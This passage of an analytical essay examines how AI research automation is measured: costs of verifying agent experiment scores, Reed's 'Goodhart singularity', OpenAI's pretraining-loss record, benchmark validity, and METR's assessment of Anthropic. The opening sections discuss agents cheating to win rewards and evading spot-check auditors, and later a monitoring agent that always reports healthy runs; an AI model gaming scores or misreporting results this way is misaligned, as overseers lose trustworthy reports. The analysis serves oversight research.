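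| Check | Effort | Cost | Share of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four new seeds for each of the ten best changes | 40 GPU-hours | $80 | 4% |
| An expert reads the code and logs of the winner | 2 hours at $150 | $300 | 15% |
| Old and new method, each run once at ten times the size | 200 GPU-hours | $400 | 20% |

All three together add 39%, a modest increase for a result that a company can trust more. A hidden test set adds almost no computing if suitable data exist.

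Suppose the company wants to train an agent on 100,000 such experiments, which cost $200,000 in total. Four extra seeds for each would cost another $800,000. A large company could afford that, but it would often do better to spend the money on more experiments, since seed noise averages out in training. Two hours of an expert's time per experiment would cost $30 million and occupy about 100 people for a year. One larger run per experiment would cost $20 million, and feedback would take much longer to reach the agent.

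Spot checks take less work than auditing every attempt, but they need heavy penalties to deter cheating. If auditors examine one attempt in 20 and always recognise cheating, an agent loses on average by cheating only if the penalty is more than 19 times the reward it would win. If auditors recognise only half of the cases, the penalty must be more than 39 times the reward. A heavy penalty also gives the agent more reason to find cheats that auditors miss.

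A repaired score can therefore stay cheap if a program can do the repairs, for example by hiding the answers, isolating the scorer or using new seeds. Much of the work on kernels and training efficiency can be scored this way. Where only an expert or a much larger run can reveal the fault, a company can still afford to check the results it plans to use, but most of the rewards in training would have to come from the unrepaired score.

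## Do lower loss and higher benchmark scores mean more capable AI?

An agent could achieve all its scores without cheating, on fresh data and with many random seeds, and still improve nothing that matters outside the laboratory. Patel's argument for an intelligence explosion rules this out by assuming, in its last step, that the systems produced by automated research can also learn open-ended work, such as running a company.

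### Reed's "Goodhart singularity"

The most direct attack on that step comes from Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*. Reed accepts that AI may automate AI research and that scores may then rise quickly. He doubts that the resulting systems could cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company, because a closed data centre has no supply of real problems. His argument has four premises:

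1. An AI gets good at most tasks only by practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data that a model would need to practise most tasks.
3. Learning from fewer examples doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap. Nobody in the data centre can tell whether success in a simulation would be success in the world, and some of the necessary information doesn't exist until people act.

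Reed concludes that the data will have to come from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive. An isolated AI that improved itself against benchmarks would only appear to approach superintelligence, and he calls this a Goodhart singularity.

To support the first premise, he notes that AI's abilities are uneven. Models that outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam could still lose at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, where an engineer may spend a week on an environment to fix one observed failure. Companies would be unlikely to pay for such narrow work if skills carried over easily from one task to another.

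This is good evidence that practice is the surest way to gain a skill, but weaker evidence that it is the only way. Faraday, the agent trained to replicate machine-learning papers, also did well on papers about weather and materials. But the models that learned to predict which language-processing idea would perform better were right only about half the time in other areas. Skills seem to carry over to some neighbouring fields, but they may not carry over to running a company, which is much further from AI research than weather forecasting is.

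To support the second and third premises, Reed asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that reaching today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most tasks lack the kind of data the internet provided for programming. For example, people have written a lot of commentary and advice about negotiating but have left few records of the steps involved. Training on such text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

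"No examples" is too strong for many office jobs, though. Emails, spreadsheets and meeting notes record many of the steps, but other companies own them. An AI company can buy access to these records faster than it can deploy its models across the economy. Patel and Han's finding that data contributed more than models to efficiency fits Reed's view. But part of that contribution came from better ways of extracting and filtering text, which automated researchers could improve with work done entirely inside a data centre.

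Reed's fourth premise is strongest for markets and politics. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that people reveal what they want through their choices, so no simulator can predict how millions of customers will respond to a new product. He admits that this part is speculative. The premise applies much less to engineering, where physical laws determine whether a design works. AI companies also aren't confined to closed data centres, since customers already use their models and some share the results.

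An automated researcher could try to invent a system that learns on the job and so needs little data in advance. Reed replies that researchers couldn't tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But they could test it on thousands of unfamiliar games and programming languages. Whether a method that learns new games quickly would also learn a new job quickly again depends on how far skills carry over, so much of Reed's argument rests on his first premise.

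### The case for pretraining loss

Loss is a better answer to Reed than any single benchmark, because it can cover almost everything people write about. Knowing some law helps a model predict the next line of a court judgment, and knowing some mechanics helps it predict the next line of a repair manual. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor and sees most other methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that results. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a token to which a model gives probability $p$ can be stored in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the better a model predicts text, the less space the text takes to store.

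Low loss is also hard to fake on text written after a model's training ended. The model can't have memorised that text, so it can only lower its loss by giving higher probabilities to what people wrote. However, it is easy to make a capable model have high loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite loss however capable it was. This is a problem for anyone who wants to limit AI by setting a limit on its loss, but not for a company that rewards agents for lowering it.

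Reed's comparison with chess commentary still applies, because a model can predict an account of a negotiation without being able to negotiate. He makes an exception for programming, where the text is the work.

### OpenAI's record

OpenAI's published record covers 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that OpenAI measured all of them on the same held-out sample of its own code. By Reed's reasoning, loss should track ability best on data like this, so the record is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

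The table lists figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) alongside $e^{-L}$ for each loss $L$. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct next tokens.

| Model or level | Loss | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
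| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the loss record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of 4 to 10 times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

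Loss dropped early, stayed nearly flat for a long time except for one dip, and then fell steeply starting with GPT-5.3, so the first line's steady decline doesn't really match the record. At 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between late 2022 and early 2026, but it fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they came out almost three years apart. The dip was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that did about as well as the much later GPT-5.5.

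The scaling law predicts that steady growth in computing will lower loss by less each year, so a steep fall needs an explanation. If $R$ is the reducible loss and $g$ is the growth rate of effective compute (the amount of computing times the efficiency of the methods), loss falls at a rate of $\alpha R g$. With $\alpha$ fixed and $R$ no larger than before, a sevenfold speed-up in the fall of loss means that $g$ rose at least sevenfold. If effective compute had been doubling once a year, it would have had to start doubling about every seven weeks.

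The rise looks less dramatic if $g$ was unusually low beforehand. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. With a backlog of ideas and unused computing power, OpenAI could then have made several large advances within months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have included it as the baseline for judging other explanations.

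Anthropic's figures partly support this account. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat beforehand while Anthropic's had kept falling. The two companies used different test data, so their losses can't be compared directly. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, its loss should start to fall more slowly once it has caught up.

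Some of the change could also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens held 5% more text on average, a model that predicted the text as well as GPT-4 would have a loss per token of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference would hide two years of progress at the earlier rate and make the later speed-up look bigger. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but adds that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

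Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look more capable than they are. Ivanov's results suggest this matters little. He measured the loss of open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly.

OpenAI's record doesn't show why the loss fell. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods. Even that plot wouldn't show whether people or AI systems had found the methods. The fall is therefore compatible with both the start of a software intelligence explosion and human researchers finishing a delayed project.

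### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Loss helps to predict ability. Kaplan writes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study that Pachocki helped to supervise, found that models with lower loss reason better when they can't write out intermediate steps. But Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth managed to predict which abilities would appear at which loss.

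However, models with equal losses can have very different abilities, as GPT-4o and o3 do. Lorica attributes much of o3's higher capability score to reinforcement learning. Scores on Epoch AI's capability index kept rising during OpenAI's plateau, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December.

Even if OpenAI had measured its models after reinforcement learning, the gains would barely have appeared in the loss. Techkoll reports that Kaplan said large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on Epoch AI's index while hardly changing loss. Loss measures how well a model predicts each token of text written by others. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model to use its own text well, for instance by trying an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again.

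Ivanov estimated how much ability can grow while loss stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's index score from its base model's loss and its release date. Together, these explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. So about half of the progress could have happened without lower loss. The sample is small, and Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' models. Some of the 6.9 points may also reflect training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

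The dates of the accelerations don't match either. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the pace of Epoch AI's index doubled in 2024 mainly because OpenAI's models started improving faster, which coincided with its first reasoning models. OpenAI's loss was flat at the time. In 2026, loss fell much faster, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break in trend at that point.

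In a research note that Techkoll summarises, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR suggest that scores on both indices can rise with little change in loss because the indices let models write at length, and some models use long outputs better than others. If this source of progress slowed just as pretraining sped up, scores could keep rising at the same pace. METR presents this only as a possible explanation, in a format that gets less review than its reports.

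Loss is therefore a useful but incomplete reward for automated research. An agent rewarded only for lowering loss would have received no reward for the reinforcement learning that produced most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so its reward would also need to include benchmark scores.

### Do benchmarks measure a general ability?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares this to human intelligence tests, where scores on tasks as different as reaction time and general knowledge all correlate positively. Because benchmark scores are correlated, Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into a single index. The correlation also seems to count against Reed's claim that models get good only at what they practise.

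But scores can correlate even if skills in one field don't carry over to another. Suppose every company adds training tasks in law, mathematics and programming each year, and none of the three helps with the others. Newer models would still beat older ones in all three, so the scores would correlate. Nearly all popular benchmarks also consist of questions with checkable answers, so correlations between them are little evidence about work that nobody can check. A better way to test Reed's premise is to train a model in one field and test it in another.

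### Is progress accelerating?

Even if scores reflect a general ability, they may not show how fast it is growing. Lewis argues that claims about speed need an interval scale, on which one unit always means the same amount, as one degree Celsius does for temperature. He thinks no measure of AI ability uses such a scale. If one student gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to say the first is 50% better.

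Epoch AI's index tries to solve this with a model from the theory of exams. Each AI system $m$ has an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

With a steepness of 1, a system that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is one unit below. Raising a score from 50% to 88% therefore counts as twice as much progress as raising it from 27% to 50%. That ratio depends on the choice of curve, and with the complementary log-log, a common asymmetric curve, the first gain would be only 1.4 times as large as the second.

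Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, because it hardly changes the overall trend. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the scores can only be used to rank the models. People also design new benchmarks to tell current models apart, so a change in the index may partly reflect a change in the benchmarks. Lewis suggests that this could explain why Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon both began rising faster in 2024. If so, the two don't really corroborate each other.

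The two measures also give different impressions of the same progress. Suppose the index rises by 10 points every year and each 10 points doubles the time horizon. Progress looks steady on the index, but it seems to speed up sharply on the horizon, which goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 hours. Lewis points out that if ability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier AI progress combined. Fithian's finding that equal multiples of human time aren't equally hard for AI is another reason not to treat ability as proportional to the horizon. Loss has the same problem, because a fall of 0.01 may add very little ability at one level of loss and a great deal at another.

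Some measures have meaningful units but don't measure ability. A compute multiplier, for example, measures savings in computing, which is useful to a company that pays for chips, but it doesn't measure how much more the resulting model can do.

Lewis's objection matters little for training an agent on research, which mostly requires scores that rank two methods correctly. It matters more for forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's results into the AI Futures Model, they assumed that taste would keep improving at the same rate per point on Epoch AI's index. The size of those future points will depend partly on benchmarks that nobody has written yet.

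## What do measurements inside AI companies show?

AI companies' records of the work they give to agents can be used to test whether agents learn best where a program can check the result. If they do, agents should take over monitoring and coding first, while people continue to choose problems and decide what to scale up. Finding this pattern would be only moderate support, because code also has more training text than strategy does, which could explain the same pattern. The most informative cases are easily checked tasks that agents do badly and vague tasks that they do well.

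### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

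By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Every category grew between January and August. Code was the largest category in January. Technical help and the monitoring of runs grew notably, while high-level planning remained a tiny share of the output. This is the predicted order, but counting tokens exaggerates it, because a research plan may fill one page while the code for it fills thousands of lines.

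Better evidence is that researchers now ask for less technical help. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined. Troubleshooting is easy to check because a repaired job usually runs.

### How OpenAI counts successes

OpenAI published a second report under the same main title in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents finished without human intervention:

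| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

For the September report, an AI classifier examined records of the agents' work and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. The November comparison used an updated method.

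Leaving out uncertain outcomes makes the success rates more reliable, but they then cover only the delegated tasks that are easier to check. For example, a task is excluded if nobody can tell whether the agent chose a good research direction. Success on the excluded tasks could be much lower.

Changes in which tasks researchers delegate can also move the success rates, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose agents finish 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones, and never improve. If routine tasks rise from 26% to 72% of what researchers assign, overall success rises from 23% to 46%, which is the reported change. It is at least as plausible that researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length, in which case the doubling understates the improvement. OpenAI could separate changes in delegation from improvement in the agents by giving old and new agents the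 same sample of past tasks.

An intervention doesn't always mean that the agent would have failed, either. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says that agents fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks, but OpenAI reported that they finished 25% without help. Some of the other 75% may have succeeded with a little guidance.

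### Checkable tasks that agents do badly

That 25% is for writing inference code, which runs a finished model and serves it to users. The rate for monitoring training runs was 79%. Both figures cover August to mid-October. The higher rate for monitoring fits the prediction, since a crash or a jump in loss is obvious within minutes. The lower rate for inference code doesn't, because a program can test whether the code gives the right output and time how fast it runs.

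Differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. Serving code has to work with a large existing system, many kinds of hardware and unpredictable traffic, and a quick test covers little of that. The coding tasks may also have been longer. The monitoring rate may overstate the agents' ability. If nothing is wrong in three out of four checks, an agent that always reports a healthy run will be right 75% of the time. Even so, the low rate for inference code is evidence that a good test is not enough, at least when agents have to work in a large and unfamiliar system.

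One of Anthropic's measurements strongly matches the prediction, and another appears not to. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic regularly asks new models to make training code run faster, and a program can time the result. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. On a simple reading of the prediction, progress on such tasks should have come late.

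| Work | How easily a result can be checked | Company record |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Faults show quickly | 79% unaided at OpenAI |
| Speeding up training code | Timer and correctness test | From 3 to 52 times as fast at Anthropic |
| Inference and serving code | Tests and timings, but many conditions to cover | 25% unaided at OpenAI |
| Hardest, least-specified coding | Unclear request, though the code can still be run | 76% success at Anthropic |
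| Research priorities | Slowly, if at all | People still decide at OpenAI |

The companies chose different tasks, so the 76% and the 25% aren't comparable. A vague request can also produce a result that is easy to check, such as when a researcher asks an agent to find out why a job keeps crashing. The records fit the prediction best at the extremes. Among coding tasks, how easily a program can check the result doesn't predict success well.

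### METR's assessment of Anthropic

OpenAI's success rates don't show whether its models are improving faster. METR investigated the same question about Anthropic's models between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

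The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper. Most of METR's team settled on about twice the old rate, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

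Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos, but that a lasting change of pace looks more likely once the internal models are included.

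METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October. If the rate had doubled by then, the other factors alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

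Another researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more now that they have AI. Research would speed up in this way if AI automated the checkable work first and left people to judge the results. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though staff described early signs that it soon might. Anthropic's comparison of proposed next steps suggests that models are also getting better at some judgments.

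The index covers only well-specified tasks and doesn't show which stages of research AI has sped up.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of training, forecasts, and details of what was slowing research down. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. This matters more than usual because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

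Details about bottlenecks would be especially useful. Chips would be the main limit if researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments, while human judgment would be if they had more results than they could evaluate. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but the reasons for that finding aren't public. Separate figures for the stages of model training would test the prediction much more directly than a single index, but METR didn't publish those either.

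Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The information could help competitors, but the redactions also hid how close some figures were to a threshold. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's public August report described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

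### Faster researchers and faster progress

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The estimate could be right for part of the work while the overall speed-up is only twofold, since by Amdahl's law, making 55% of a project 12 times faster makes the whole project about twice as fast.

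In a survey, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents, instead of asking them for a multiplier. The median answer was 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff. If those answers are accurate, the agents are worth about as much as 43% more compute (1/0.7) or 67% more people (1/0.6). These benefits are large, but far smaller than a factor of 12 might suggest. The question was hypothetical, though, and people may dislike losing colleagues for reasons other than lost output.

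In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

Counts of code avoid these problems but have others. Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must still have more than doubled researchers' effective output under each of several standard economic models. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. If agents write three lines where a person would have written one, much of the apparent gain disappears. Some of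 Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Spending on agents is an even weaker measure of progress. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI notes that such increases can come from more expensive models or changes in how agents behave, as well as from more work.

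### Hours on benchmarks, minutes at work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks company data show that influential forecasts are badly wrong. He compares the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time with the length that benchmarks imply. He estimates METR's time horizon for the leading models of 1 September at 26.7 hours. His central estimates for internal work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the METR horizon is 133 times as long as the first and 177 times as long as the second.

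Naam blames the way people build benchmarks. A benchmark needs tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, so it tends to leave out the messiness of real work, even within computer science. If he is right, agents can do less in a research organisation than their success on checkable research problems suggests.

The estimates below are a rough check, made by fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's published success rates at the midpoints of the two time bands, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

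| Chance of success | Horizon in March | Horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80% is close to Naam's, but it is much less certain than the figure for 50% because it requires extending the curve far below the shortest band. The horizon hardly grew at 80%, which fits Naam's claim that real-world progress is much slower than forecasts assume, but it doubled about every five months at 50%. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months on METR's tasks.

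One of three objections Naam lists from critics is that Epoch AI's index, from which he derives the 26.7 hours, may not be the right measure. METR's direct tests support this objection, since their horizons of up to 27 hours are for 50% success, not 80%. The rough equivalent at 80% is about 7 hours, which would reduce the gap from 133-fold to about 35-fold.

Naam also compared models of equal capability and still found a 33-fold gap for OpenAI and a 41-fold gap for Google. Even if Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI, its lead can't explain the gaps between matched models. Anthropic's agents might do better on real tasks than their benchmark scores suggest, but the company hasn't released data detailed enough to tell.

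The last objection is that researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, whereas benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If a fifth of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed on more than 80% of them. Removing that fifth from the calculation above would raise OpenAI's 80% horizon from 16 to about 44 minutes. METR's 7 hours would still be roughly ten times as long.

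Some of the remaining gap may come from counting every intervention as a failure, or from errors in estimating how long the tasks take humans. Naam's exact ratios are therefore doubtful, but his main point holds. Agents do much worse on researchers' actual requests than on benchmark tasks of similar length, even when OpenAI can tell whether the work succeeded.

### The data still missing

In March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) anticipated several of these problems in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They point out that existing benchmarks mainly test software engineering, with little on generating research ideas or choosing among them. They also found little data on the consequences of automation, such as how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI.

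They propose over a dozen measures and recommend using them together because each can mislead by itself. Some would show how far automation has gone, such as how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a company employs and how much of its research spending goes to computing instead of people. OpenAI's November report has since covered researchers' time and the cost of agents relative to labour.

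The measure most relevant to research taste is how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions. OpenAI says that people decide what to scale up, but an agent has more influence if a person approves nearly all its recommendations than if they use it only to draw graphs. A useful record would include whether a person or an agent proposed each large run, whether anyone overruled the proposal and how the run turned out.

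Experiments that randomly assign work to people with and without AI would show more clearly how AI affects speed. Chan and colleagues warn that such experiments take much more effort than surveys, and METR has found that many developers no longer want to work without AI.

Safety research needs its own measurements because its results are harder to score. OpenAI reports that contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September, but this measures where people put their effort, not how much safer the models became. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing how much AI speeds up safety teams with how much it speeds up other teams. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic withdrew a related check on how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

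Companies have commercial reasons to keep some of this information private. Chan and colleagues therefore propose that governments collect the most sensitive measures confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Outside groups could estimate headcounts and computing resources from public sources. Industry totals would protect trade secrets better than company figures, but they would hide the differences between companies that Naam's critics think matter.
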